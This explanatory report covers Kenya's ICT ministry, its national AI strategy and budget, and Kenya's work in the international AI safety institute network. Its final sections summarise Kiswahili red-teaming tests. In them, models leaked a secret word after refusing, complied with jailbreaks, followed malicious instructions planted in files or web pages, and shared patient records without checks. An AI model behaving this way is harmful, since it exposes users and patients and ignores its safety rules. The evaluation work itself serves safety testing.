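# Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy: its AI strategy and its role in the international AI safety network

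## What is Kenya's ICT ministry, and who in government decides on AI?

Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy is responsible for telecommunications, broadcasting, online public services and technology policy. It wrote the country's first national AI plan, the Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030 (the Strategy), launched it on 27 March 2025, and is now drafting a national AI policy. In November 2024 Kenya became the only African founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network). When it joined, Kenya had no AI safety institute, which is a public body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks.

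Others in government also shape AI policy alongside the ministry. Ambassador Philip Thigo, who led Kenya's delegation to the Network's first meeting, is the president's Special Envoy on Technology and works outside the ministry. Since June 2026, a Cabinet committee has been responsible for steering AI policy across government. A senator has also introduced an AI bill that the ministry did not write.

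### Strategy, policy, bill and act

Kenyan officials and newspapers refer to strategies, policies, bills and acts, which differ in legal force. A strategy sets goals and lists projects, and nobody breaks the law by ignoring it. A policy states the government's position and the institutions and rules it means to create. Officials draft laws from it, but it does not bind companies either. A bill is a proposed law that Parliament has yet to pass. It becomes an act, which regulators and courts can enforce, once Parliament passes it and the president signs it.

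Kenya has an AI strategy, a draft AI and Other Emerging Technologies Policy (2026), and the Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026, which Senator Karen Nyamu sponsors as a private member. It has no AI act, but the Data Protection Act, 2019, is in force and applies to AI systems' processing of personal data.

Ogada (2026), in *State tightens rules on AI use of Kenyans' data*, reported on 24 July 2026 that the government had unveiled its first national AI policy, with new safeguards for citizens' data. The policy was still a draft, and the ministry was asking for public comments on it that month (*Call for Comments on the Draft Kenya Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), so it had not yet tightened any rules.

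### The ministry and the bodies around it

A Cabinet Secretary, the Kenyan equivalent of a minister, is the ministry's political head and oversees two state departments: the State Department for ICT and Digital Economy and the State Department for Broadcasting and Telecommunications. Each has its own budget and is run by its own senior official, called a Principal Secretary. The National Treasury's *FY 2025 26 MTEF Sector Composition* (2024), which sorts government departments for budgeting, lists the two as votes 1122 and 1123, respectively.

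Kenya's State Department for ICT and Digital Economy handles AI work, though its list of functions in *About ICT and Digital Economy* does not mention AI by name. The closest functions are national ICT policy, data protection policy, promoting innovation and the digital economy, and technical support to other ministries. Kilonzo's *State unveils sweeping reforms to embed digital systems in public service* describes a reorganisation that placed AI work in a specific directorate. Within a year, the department set up four directorates, including one for Digital Economy and Emerging Technologies, which works with companies on software, outsourcing, electronics manufacturing, cloud services and AI. The government also created 48 ICT directorates in other ministries and agencies. These report to the accounting officers of their own institutions, so the ICT ministry can coordinate them but does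 not command them.

Four public bodies near the ministry matter for AI, and their independence varies.

The ICT Authority, established by a legal notice in 2013, is a state corporation that runs government ICT systems and sets standards for them. It answers to the ministry. The Konza Technopolis Development Authority also answers to the ministry and is developing a technology city south-east of Nairobi that houses a national data centre. A presidential order created the Konza authority in 2012, and Ngugi (2026), in *Kenya's Digital Transformation Center Enters Phase II With Delivery as the Test*, lists a Technopolis Act among the country's digital frameworks.

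The ICT department lists the office of the Data Protection Commissioner, which enforces the Data Protection Act, among its institutions and keeps responsibility for data protection policy. However, the act requires the Commissioner to act independently, and the president appoints the Commissioner with the approval of the National Assembly. The ministry can therefore shape the rules and the conditions the Commissioner works under, but it has no legal power to decide a complaint against an AI company.

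The Communications Authority of Kenya has the strongest formal claim to independence because its founding law protects it from government control, although the Cabinet Secretary appoints several members of its board. According to the OECD's *Blockchain and AI Task Force* page, its remit includes broadcasting, telecommunications, cybersecurity, electronic commerce and postal services. This remit does not cover AI as such, but the Authority deals with AI when a licensed network, a broadcaster or a security incident is involved.

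Cybersecurity is bringing more offices into AI policy. Ngugi also mentions a new National Cybersecurity Agency. Ngamate reports in *Government moves to bolster cybersecurity, tighten AI governance* that Raymond Omollo, the Principal Secretary for internal security, has warned that digitisation exposes the country to more attacks. A national framework against AI-enabled threats such as deepfakes is still at the proposal stage. A government technical committee proposed it in December 2026, as Whitehead (2026) reported on the 4th in *Kenya Committee Proposes National Framework to Counter AI-Enabled Cyber Threats and Deepfakes*.

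### How AI reached the ministry

The ministry first took up AI as a secondary part of its work on blockchain, the best-known kind of distributed ledger. A distributed ledger is a database that many computers hold in matching copies, so that no single party can secretly alter a record. In February 2018 Joe Mucheru, then the ICT Cabinet Secretary, appointed what became the Distributed Ledgers Technology and Artificial Intelligence Taskforce. Baraka FM's *Bitange Ndemo to head digital technologies taskforce at ICT ministry* (2018) quotes the official notice, which covered AI, 5G and the internet of things as well as distributed ledgers. Bitange Ndemo, a University of Nairobi professor who had once been the ministry's top official, chaired the taskforce. Its 14 members included people from the telecoms company Safaricom, IBM's research arm and the universities.

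Mucheru wanted a progress report within three months. In November 2018 Michael Onyango, a member of the taskforce, told a university audience that it had finished a 192-page report, according to *Blockchain taskforce ready with report* (Kondo, 2018). Ndemo handed the report to Mucheru eight months later, on 25 July 2019. The version released then had 123 pages.

The taskforce's report made 12 recommendations, which Business Daily's *Charting the way forward in Kenya's Blockchain adoption* describes in some detail. The taskforce saw corruption as the main problem and tamper-resistant records as the remedy. It wanted the state to automate land records, distribute farm subsidies through a blockchain token, and build a national gateway for digital payments. It suggested that Kenya issue a digital coin to pay for infrastructure. It also proposed that the electoral commission try using blockchain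 to tally votes, starting with county assembly seats and moving up to the presidency once people trusted the system. It said less about AI, proposing it for detecting fraud, tracing unsafe food and training farmers.

Nanjala Nyabola, who examined the taskforce's report for a commission at the University of Oxford, concluded in *Old Cracks, New Tech* (2021) that the government saw ledgers as far more useful than AI for improving governance. The report's two practical Kenyan examples of AI both came from start-ups. Twiga Foods used AI alongside blockchain to judge which small traders could have credit, and M-Shule used AI to fit lessons to each pupil. Two of the taskforce's other recommendations look more important in hindsight: regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test products under a regulator's supervision before full rules apply, and a national "brains trust" to warn the ministry of developments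 in AI abroad.

According to Korir (2019), writing for the ministry, Mucheru promised at the handover that Kenyans would have a chance to comment, that the report would then go to Parliament, and that the government would fully support the recommendations. Nyabola found that by May 2021 the government had begun to carry out only one of them, a single identity database called Huduma Namba. In October 2021 the High Court quashed the rollout of Huduma cards because the government had not first assessed the risks to personal data, and a later government replaced the scheme. Nyabola complained more broadly that Kenyan technology policy produced major declarations but "very little in terms of implementation and visible action". That is fair on the taskforce's record, although its sandbox idea came back six years later in the Strategy.

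The ministry then adopted a plan for the whole digital economy, the National Digital Master Plan 2022–2032, on 12 April 2022, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Information, Communications and Technology, Innovation and Youth Affairs adopted National*, whose title uses the ministry's name at the time. Most of the plan covered physical and administrative works, such as 100,000 kilometres of fibre-optic cable. Mucheru also spoke of two software factories and two electronics factories, which he expected to employ more than 10,000 software engineers and others, according to ITWeb Africa's *Kenya launches ten-year ICT Masterplan to capitalise on innovation*.

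*The Kenya National Digital Master Plan 2022-2032* treats emerging technologies as a cross-cutting theme rather than a main pillar, but it gives AI its own objective. Digital Watch's *Kenya National Digital Master Plan 2022-2032* quotes the warning that Kenya "cannot afford to be left behind" and describes the aim as an AI master plan that would encourage research and deployment, solve local problems and let Kenya export the results. The Strategy grew out of this commitment after almost three years, an election and three Cabinet Secretaries.

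### Who has led the ministry since 2022

President William Ruto took office in September 2022, five months after the ministry adopted the Master Plan. His first ICT Cabinet Secretary, Eliud Owalo, served from October 2022 until July 2024, when Ruto dismissed nearly the whole Cabinet during mass protests. Owalo inherited the call for an AI plan, but the ministry had not published one by the time he left. By 2025 he was back in government as Deputy Head of Public Service, responsible for tracking delivery across ministries, according to The Standard's *Performance and Delivery Department scrapped as Ruto restructures government*.

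Margaret Ndung'u followed in August 2024 and stayed about five months. Kenya joined the Network during her term, but Thigo led the delegation. Ruto named her replacement the next month.

That replacement was William Kabogo, a former governor of Kiambu County. He took office in January 2025 and launched the Strategy ten weeks later, so much of the drafting preceded him. At the launch he linked the Strategy to the Master Plan and thanked the European Union, Germany, Britain and Canada's International Development Research Centre for supporting its development, according to the ministry's *Kenya's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy 2025-2030 launched*. He was still Cabinet Secretary in July 2026, when the ministry put the draft Policy out for comment and he spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai.

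John Tanui has provided continuity in the work. He became Principal Secretary for ICT and the Digital Economy in December 2022, after running the Konza authority, and has served under all three Cabinet Secretaries. He announced the new directorates, and at the Strategy's launch he pointed to a skills centre for digital technology and AI that the ministry had opened with the United Nations Development Programme. Because the ministry's political head changed three times in little more than two years, the Principal Secretary's office probably held most of the institutional memory.

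### The Special Envoy and the Cabinet committee

The Special Envoy on Technology represents the president in technology diplomacy. Thigo held the post in September 2026, when Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reported on his work towards an international declaration on AI safety. He has more experience negotiating about AI than anyone who has headed the ministry, and he joined the UN Secretary-General's advisory board on AI in 2023. *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules* (Orwongo, 2026) says that Kenya has helped carry out the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation, and helped set up the UN's scientific panel and intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

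Kenya's AI diplomacy has had some success. In December 2025, Kenya led countries at the UN Environment Assembly in adopting the first global resolution on AI and environmental sustainability. Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates resisted, and the final text left out earlier references to the water and energy that AI systems consume.

The envoy also works on domestic policy. *TechPlomacy* (2026), the January 2026 newsletter of the Office of the Special Envoy on Technology, describes a meeting with Lee Kinyanjui, the Cabinet Secretary for trade, about supporting start-ups and raising Kenyan capital for technology firms. Promoting innovation and the digital economy is also a listed function of the ICT department, so the two offices' work overlaps here. The envoy has the advantage of speaking for the president, but the directorates, budget votes and state corporations needed to carry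 out policy belong to the ministry.

Such overlap is one reason to want a body above individual ministries. On 30 June 2026 the Cabinet created one, the Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence. *Cabinet establishes AI committee to drive artificial intelligence agenda* (Etyang, 2026) reports that the committee is to lead the national AI strategy, coordinate policy across government and oversee the development of governance frameworks. It is also to promote AI for productivity, public services and jobs, and to put safeguards in place.

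The AI committee's membership is not public. *Cabinet orders DCI probe after Ksh.6.2B payroll fraud uncovered* (Omondi, 2026) drew on the official account of the meeting, which stated the committee's purpose but named no chair or members. The omission stands out because the Cabinet set up a second committee that day, on the coming El Niño rains, and gave it a chair, Deputy President Kithure Kindiki, and a contingency plan to activate immediately. Ruto presided over the meeting that created the AI committee, but the reports do not name him as its chair.

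The committee also does not appear to have announced any decision by early December 2026. *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis by CIPIT, the technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, supports the idea but still describes the committee's significance as potential. CIPIT's case for the committee is sensible. The Strategy itself lists fragmented, uncoordinated work as a weakness, and a Cabinet committee can settle disputes over mandates and money that the ICT ministry has no authority to settle alone. But the draft Policy would add a steering committee, a statutory council and a secretariat inside the ministry, and it is unclear how these would share coordination with the Cabinet committee, whose members are not yet publicly known.

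## What does the national AI strategy promise, and what has been delivered?

In its *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025), the Government of Kenya aims to make the country Africa's leading hub for building AI models. The strategy lists 27 objectives and 87 "flagship projects", which range from faster broadband to a chip factory. Only two of the projects have a deadline, and the project tables have no columns for cost or responsible agency.

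### How the ministry drafted it

The drafting team first reviewed other countries' AI plans and held three workshops, where a large group of people working on AI discussed the strategy's vision, principles and topics. The participants then elected a smaller working group from among themselves, which met four times in person and twice online. The team also interviewed officials and donors, ran focus groups with companies, universities and civil society, and held town halls in county innovation hubs. People in 17 of Kenya's 47 counties answered an online survey, and most respondents were from academia, civil society and business.

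All this produced 593 options, according to the draft that the ministry circulated in January 2025, *Kenya National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy 2025* (2025). That was too many for one plan, so the team graded each option from A to D and kept the A grades, which the draft defines as "vital to survival as Kenya". Some of the options they kept, such as a course to teach 1,000 potential investors how to judge AI products, seem less important than that. The team then presented the text at two validation workshops, one for the public sector and one for the wider AI community. According to the Strategy, those present largely agreed with it. Any objections are not on record.

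Germany and the European Union paid for the work on the Strategy through GIZ, the German government's development agency. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, an international network that promotes better use of data, ran the project, with Timothy Waema of the University of Nairobi as lead consultant.

The working group had 24 members. Four came from GIZ, the agency handling the donors' money. Three came from the ministry, two from Safaricom, and one each from Microsoft and the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, the former British prime minister's advisory organisation. Other members came from banks, law firms, start-ups, the Kenya Bureau of Standards and the defence ministry. GIZ had more seats than the ministry whose plan it was, but that ministry held seven of the eight places on the steering committee above the group. Microsoft was planning a large data centre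 in Kenya at the time. Officials and donors had told the drafting team in interviews that big technology companies had too much influence and were crowding out smaller Kenyan firms.

The final text of March 2025 differs from the January draft mainly in details. It adds safety audits, a commitment to define "AI rights", and a framework for including women, people with disabilities and other under-represented groups. It drops two measures, the number of AI start-ups that raise at least $10 million within five years and the number of training workshops on inclusive AI. The editing looks hurried. The published table of Kenya's limitations still contains an instruction to expand a definition, and Principal Secretary Tanui thanks the Cabinet Secretary for "her support" in the acknowledgements, although William Kabogo had replaced Margaret Ndung'u by then.

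### Three pillars and four enablers

The Strategy has three pillars, which are what Kenya wants to build, and four enablers, which are the conditions for building them. The table lists two flagship projects from each, with one of the indicators the ministry is to use to measure progress.

| Theme | Examples of flagship projects | One indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar: digital infrastructure | Three AI-capable data centres within five years (1.2.1); a national chip factory within five years (1.4.2) | Number of local data centres that meet a named technical standard |
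| Pillar: data | A national data policy (2.1.1); data labs with cleaned datasets for researchers (2.3.2) | Number of data labs |
| Pillar: research and innovation | Regional research centres (3.1.2); cloud credits, data and tools for 500 AI start-ups (3.4.3) | Number of foundational AI models developed in Kenya |
| Enabler: governance | A national AI policy (5.1.1); an AI risk and safety institute (5.2.3) | Number of ethical and safety policies and regulations adopted |
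| Enabler: talent | AI lessons in schools (4.1.2); AI specialisms in two public-sector training schemes (4.3.2) | Number of people with "deep AI skills" |
| Enabler: investment | An AI innovation fund (6.2.1); special economic zones for AI (6.2.2) | Share of the National Research Fund that goes to AI |
| Enabler: ethics and inclusion | Compulsory ethical impact assessments for public-sector AI (7.1.1); a complaints system (7.1.4) | Fall in reported incidents of harmful AI |

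The Strategy also lists AI uses that the government wants to try first, most of them in local languages. They include a chatbot for pregnant women, audio advice for farmers and virtual assistants for public services. These projects are much more modest than a chip factory and probably closer to what Kenyan developers can deliver by 2030.

The plan is weakest on work. People at the town halls feared losing jobs to automation and asked the government to consider a welfare system for displaced workers, but no flagship project takes this up. Kabogo answered at the launch that AI would automate some work but also create new jobs. The Strategy lists Kenya's young data workers as a strength and mentions those who label data for foreign AI companies through outsourcing firms such as Sama. Yet the drafting team's interviewees had said that many Kenyans were stuck in such entry-level jobs. The Strategy's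 closest measure on these workers' pay and conditions is a general review of employment law.

### Governance: standards first, a law later

The governance table starts with a policy on AI and other emerging technologies (5.1.1) and one on cybersecurity (5.1.2). Objective 5.2 covers safety. Kenya is to write its own ethical and safety standards (5.2.1) and enforce them through safety audits, technical regulations and conformity assessments, which are formal checks that a product meets a standard (5.2.2). It is also to set up a national AI risk and safety institute (5.2.3), but the entry for the institute is one line long and gives no host, staff, budget or opening date.

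Objective 5.3 sets out the order of legal changes. Officials would review existing statutes on employment, intellectual property and computer crime (5.3.1) and bring data, tax and cybersecurity laws into line across East Africa (5.3.2). They would first regulate AI itself through a "soft regulatory framework" (5.3.3), meaning guidance and codes rather than binding rules. An act would come only "as AI matures in Kenya" (5.3.4), and regulatory sandboxes would supply evidence for it in the meantime (5.3.5). A fourth objective adds an AI diplomacy programme and more public participation in policy.

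Those consulted had disagreed about this order. Some survey respondents wanted AI to develop before the state regulated it, while others wanted clear laws from the outset. Focus groups warned that too much regulation would hurt small firms most. There is a reasonable case for the soft-first approach, since a government with little experience of testing AI systems could easily write the wrong rules, and sandboxes are an inexpensive way to learn. But the Strategy also calls Kenya's existing laws insufficient for AI and warns that the resulting uncertainty deters investors and public bodies. Waiting would prolong this uncertainty, and because the Strategy gives no test for when AI has "matured", the delay could continue indefinitely.

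The indicators make it hard to hold the ministry to any of this. Objective 5.2 has one indicator, the number of ethical and safety policies and regulations adopted, with no starting figure, target or date. Because it counts documents, the ministry could report progress even if no safety audit took place and the institute had not opened. A weak code would count as much as a strict one. Kenya could also raise the count by finishing work that predates the Strategy, such as the AI code of practice that the Kenya Bureau of Standards released in draft in April 2024.

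Other indicators are better, and at least one is worse. The data centre project has a specified number, a technical standard and a five-year period, so anyone can check it. The ethics indicator would count a fall in reported incidents as progress while the government sets up a complaints system to encourage people to report them. If that system worked, reported incidents would probably rise at first.

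### The Sh152 billion and the budget

*Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub*, published in The Standard about a year after the launch, reports that the Strategy requires Sh152 billion (about $1.18 billion) and that the government has yet to resolve how to finance it. Some other accounts describe the sum as money allocated to the Strategy. The article is imprecise in places, describing the 2025 launch as recent and counting six pillars, leaving out governance. It gives no source for the Sh152 billion, and the Strategy's project tables contain no costs from which to derive it, so the figure is best treated as an estimate of unknown origin.

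The national budget shows that the government has not set aside Sh152 billion. Mwanaspoti's *ICT allocation drops to Sh8.6 billion in Budget* reports that Treasury Cabinet Secretary John Mbadi proposed Sh8.6 billion for the digital economy and creative industries in 2026/27, down from Sh12.7 billion for ICT the year before. Spread evenly over five years, Sh152 billion would be about Sh30 billion a year, three and a half times the proposed allocation.

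Half of the Sh8.6 billion goes to the Kenya Digital Economy Acceleration Project, a World Bank-backed scheme for broadband, digital skills and online government services. Its allocation rose by Sh600 million. The other items Mwanaspoti lists include fibre-optic cables, digital hubs, cybersecurity and shared government systems, but none is for AI. The 2025/26 budget included Sh3.1 billion for data centre and smart city facilities at Konza and Sh2.3 billion for a science and technology institute there. Mbadi gave no figure for Konza in 2026/27. Together, those two items were larger than the whole cut to the ICT allocation, so the cut seems to have come from the spending closest to the Strategy's infrastructure pillar.

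In November 2026, Kihaki reported in *AI budget gap raises election preparedness fears* that the government had no dedicated allocation for AI, with a general election due in 2027. Some money still goes to AI through the salaries of officials in the ministry's emerging technologies directorate and through the World Bank-backed project, which pays for related skills and connections. But without a budget line, neither Parliament nor the public can see how much the Strategy receives, and 87 projects have to compete for money intended for something else. The new Cabinet committee on AI could press the Treasury for a budget line.

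Foreign money may fill part of the gap. In November 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced a $1 billion fund for AI projects in Africa. Michael Michie, a Kenyan technology executive who is also on the working group's list, told The Standard that Kenya most lacked funding for computing power, cloud capacity and the use of AI in public services. He wanted the government to insist that any deal include local skills and infrastructure, local control where needed, and wider economic benefits.

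### What the ministry has delivered

The AI policy has advanced further than the other governance projects, but it is still a draft. In September 2026, Kimaiyo wrote in *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* that the country was still working towards it. The only AI bill before Parliament came from a senator, and Kenya still has no safety institute.

The ministry and the United Nations Development Programme had already opened their skills centre, which trains public servants, when the Strategy came out. The Strategy commits the government to teaching its employees about ethical and inclusive AI (7.3.2), but its only indicator for that objective is the percentage increase in public awareness of AI, which does not measure how many officials have been trained. Training that people received before March 2025 cannot count as a result of the Strategy, and the drafting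 team's interviewees said that more than 40,000 Kenyans already had some AI training.

The three data centres and the chip factory are not due until 2030. The ministry does not appear to have completed any of them, and the budget items reported for 2026/27 include no chip factory. The factory looks the least likely of the four to be built, because chip-making needs very reliable power, specialised suppliers and billions of dollars, and the Strategy offers little beyond regional trade incentives to attract suppliers and investment. The prospects for the data centres are easier to judge, because Kenya has already tried to get a very large one built.

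### The Microsoft and G42 data centre

President Ruto announced the project during a state visit to Washington in May 2024, ten months before the Strategy's launch. Microsoft and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi in which Microsoft had invested $1.5 billion, were to spend $1 billion on a first phase. G42 would build the data centre at Olkaria, about 100 kilometres north-west of Nairobi, where geothermal plants turn underground heat into electricity. Microsoft would use it for its first East African cloud region, a group of data centres that serves customers nearby. According to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026), the Biden administration orchestrated the deal.

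This one project would have cost about Sh130 billion, nearly as much as The Standard's figure for the whole Strategy. The Strategy cites the companies' commitment as evidence that the government had "mobilised financing" for AI. This claim was premature because the companies had announced an investment but had not yet agreed terms with the government.

The ministry was responsible for finding public money for Kenya's side of the arrangement. It sent a concept proposal to the National Treasury, which did not clear it, according to the Kenyan news site Khusoko. By August 2025, Kenyan officials and Microsoft had established in talks that the data centre would miss its May 2026 completion date.

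When that month came, Ruto blamed the electricity supply, saying that running the facility would mean switching off half the country. Tech-ish's *Kenya Stalls $1 Billion Microsoft–G42 Data Centre Plan* (2026) puts the planned capacity at 1 gigawatt, in a country whose grid has 3,192 megawatts in total. National demand had peaked at 2,444 megawatts in January, according to Particle.news' *Microsoft–G42 Kenya AI Data Center Stalls Over Power Guarantees and Grid Limits*. The full campus would therefore have used about two-fifths as much power as the rest of the country at peak demand, when Kenya had only about 750 megawatts to spare even with every plant running. The supply was also unreliable. Khusoko cites the energy regulator's finding that customers lost power for almost nine hours a month in late 2023, against a benchmark of five.

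Ruto's explanation is sound for the full campus but much weaker for the first phase, which Particle.news reports would need about 100 megawatts. Kenya could probably have supplied that, since it is only around 4% of peak demand.

A dispute over payment explains the delay better. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that Microsoft and G42 asked the government to commit to paying for a certain amount of the centre's capacity every year. The talks broke down after the government could not offer guarantees at the level Microsoft wanted. The commitment would have given the companies a reliable customer, but taxpayers would have had to pay for computing that ministries might not need. With an ICT allocation of Sh8.6 billion, the government had good reason to hesitate. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, but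 their account fits the Treasury's earlier refusal.

Reports in May 2026 differed on whether the project had been abandoned. Semafor thought it unlikely to go ahead, while TechTrendsKE's *Kenya Slows Microsoft-G42 Data Centre Push Over Power Constraints* (2026) described it as suspended. PC Gamer quotes Tanui's reply for the ministry that the project had "not failed or withdrawn" and that its scale still needed "some structuring". Bloomberg's sources thought the companies might settle for a smaller project. In September, Microsoft gave its top East African job to Angela Nganga, a specialist in government relations. Whitehead's *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (2026) still called the data centre the company's most stalled African project.

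In August, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa* that another investor, the Greek multinational Amaco Energy Group, had since proposed a $1.5 billion AI data centre in Mombasa that would use its own power supply instead of the grid. If Amaco built it to the required technical standard, the ministry could count it towards the Strategy's target of three data centres, because the indicator covers any local data centre, whoever owns it.

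## What does Kenya do in the international network of AI safety institutes?

Kenya attends the Network's meetings, and four Kenyans have helped its members test how safely AI models behave in Kiswahili (Swahili). The published reports credit Kenya with translating, writing and marking tests, but do not mention it running any models.

### From Bletchley to San Francisco

Kenya joined the network after taking part in two international AI summits. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, it signed a declaration with 27 other countries and the European Union on the risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). In May 2024, in Seoul, it joined a broad ministerial statement on AI safety, innovation and inclusivity.

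The Network grew out of a different Seoul text, a statement of intent on AI safety science that ten countries and the EU signed, but Kenya did not. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Germany and Italy as potential members because they had signed the statement. Kenya became a founding member and they did not. The other founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

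The network's ten members met in San Francisco on 20–21 November 2024. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out four areas of work: research, testing, shared guidance on interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Members said they would share information and technical tools "where appropriate", but the statement does not commit them to providing money, staff or computing power.

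The meeting had three priorities, according to a 2024 fact sheet from NIST, the American standards agency. The first was synthetic content, such as AI-generated images and voices. The second was testing foundation models, the large models on which other products are built. The third was risk assessment, which members agreed should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, open to many stakeholders, repeated over time and reproducible.

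Governments and charities pledged more than $11 million for research on synthetic content. The fact sheet lists no Kenyan donor or recipient. The pledge most relevant to a country like Kenya was $3.8 million from USAID, the American aid agency, for work in its partner countries. However, the Trump administration dismantled USAID the following year.

Kenya also signed the statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit in February 2025, which Britain and the United States declined to sign. In December 2025 the Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government announced the change in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) after a meeting in San Diego. Britain took over as coordinator. NIST expected members to continue their discussions at the India AI Impact Summit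 in February 2026.

Kenya is still the network's only African member. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists the same ten members in its account of a meeting in Seoul that year.

### Who holds Kenya's seat

Special Envoy Thigo led Kenya's delegation at the network's launch in San Francisco. Neither *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*, by the state broadcaster KBC, nor Mabonga's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* mentions the ministry.

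The Network's founding documents do not name the Kenyan office that holds the country's seat. The mission statement describes the members as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices" but lists them by country or as the European Commission. The envoy's office is the most visible candidate, but that is an inference from who attended, and an office can lead a delegation without holding the seat.

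The reports on the Network's tests credit their Kiswahili chapters to "Kenya AISI", short for AI safety institute. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes this body as having a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years. That is hard to reconcile with the Strategy, which lists a safety institute as something Kenya has yet to set up (5.2.3). *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) also found that no African country hosted a dedicated AI safety institute or office. "Kenya AISI" is probably a label for the team that did the Kiswahili work.

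That team appears to have been Angela Kinuthia, Stephanie Kasaon, Michael Michie and Jean Wangari. The test reports give no affiliations, but they group contributors by country, and these four names come between the Japanese and South Korean ones. Segun and colleagues give Kasaon's affiliation as AI Action Lab. Michie is the technology executive who also served on the Strategy's working group. Kenya therefore seems to have relied at least partly on people from outside the ministry.

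### Testing chatbots in Kiswahili

The Network has published three joint tests. American, British and Singaporean experts led the first, a pilot in November 2024 that used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Adan and colleagues note that the model did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba, and they found no record of an African role in that analysis.

Kenya's documented work began with the second exercise, in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes how members tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The full set had 699 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). Members produced more than 6,000 translated prompts in all.

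Singapore ran the tests in every language. A third AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people at the participating institutes then checked the answers in their own languages. Kenya checked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis.

On average across languages, human reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on some types of harm. Jailbreaking was a particular weakness, with at least one model giving acceptable answers only about half the time.

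The Kenyan team's examples show how a refusal can fail. One model refused to reveal a secret word and then revealed it. Another answer gave some of the steps for an illegal act before explaining that the act was illegal. The AI judge also made mistakes, such as not counting an answer that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as a refusal.

### Testing agents: the Kiswahili results

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks as well as answering questions. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led a separate set on cybersecurity. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on both sets of tests.

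Kenya did more this time. It wrote ten new fraud tasks, about one in eight of all the fraud tasks, on topics including phishing and impersonation, and built the simulated tools for them. The Kenyan team also translated the tests into Kiswahili, marked the results and helped analyse the cybersecurity records.

The agents attempted 156 tasks in Kiswahili. Model A was a larger, closed model, and Model B was a smaller, open-weight one. The table shows how many tasks each model passed, calculated from the Kenyan team's percentages.

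| Type of task | Model A passed | Model B passed |
|---|---|---|
| The user openly asks for something harmful | 31 of 93 | 12 of 93 |
| The request is harmless, but a file or web page contains a malicious instruction | 30 of 38 | 12 of 38 |
| The request is harmless, but easy to handle unsafely | 18 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| All tasks | 79 of 156 (51%) | 31 of 156 (20%) |

The first row gives the clearest evidence about safety, because an agent could pass only by refusing outright. Model A refused one harmful request in three, and Model B about one in eight. Model B refused none of the 29 harmful requests that involved sensitive information. The other rows partly measure competence, since an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or, in the third row, by using its tools badly.

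The two models together had a pass rate of 35% in Kiswahili and about 40% in English. They differed by 31 points in Kiswahili, so the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of language. The report does not name the models, so a Kenyan bank or ministry could not use it to choose between them. The figures come from a single run, and newer models have since overtaken those used in both exercises.

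Even Model A made errors that would be serious in a Kenyan hospital. It shared patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them or whether the patients had agreed. Model B often switched to English, and its output matched the language of the task only 74% of the time.

The most useful Kenyan finding may be about the AI judges. Two models marked the agents' work as pass or fail, and in Kiswahili they disagreed with the human markers 39.6% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. In the earlier chatbot exercise, the judge and the humans disagreed on at most 5% of Kiswahili answers. The tasks and judges were different, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a model that can reliably assess Kiswahili conversation may not reliably assess agents' work in the language. The Kenyan team recommended investing in fluent human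 markers and training the judges on Kiswahili.

Neither exercise amounts to a general safety check on AI in Kiswahili. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, warn that readers could mistake the agent tests for one, although those tests do not address gaps in content safety and jailbreaking. The February exercise covered some of those harms, but only for two models.

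### What membership brings without an institute

The first argument for Kenya's membership is influence. In *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*, Opoku calls the country's recent record "a masterclass in deliberate, strategic positioning". He cites its seat in the Network and Thigo's appointment in March 2024, which made Kenya the first African country with a technology envoy. Orwongo adds that smaller countries have more influence in multilateral forums than in one-to-one dealings with major powers.

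The joint tests give this argument some support. Without Kenya, the agent exercise would have had no tasks written by an African member, and quite possibly no Kiswahili. The Kenyan team also seems to have learned from taking part. Its February chapter contains examples but no figures, while its July chapter breaks results down by model, risk, type of task and judge. There is less evidence of formal training or of lasting access to models and computing power.

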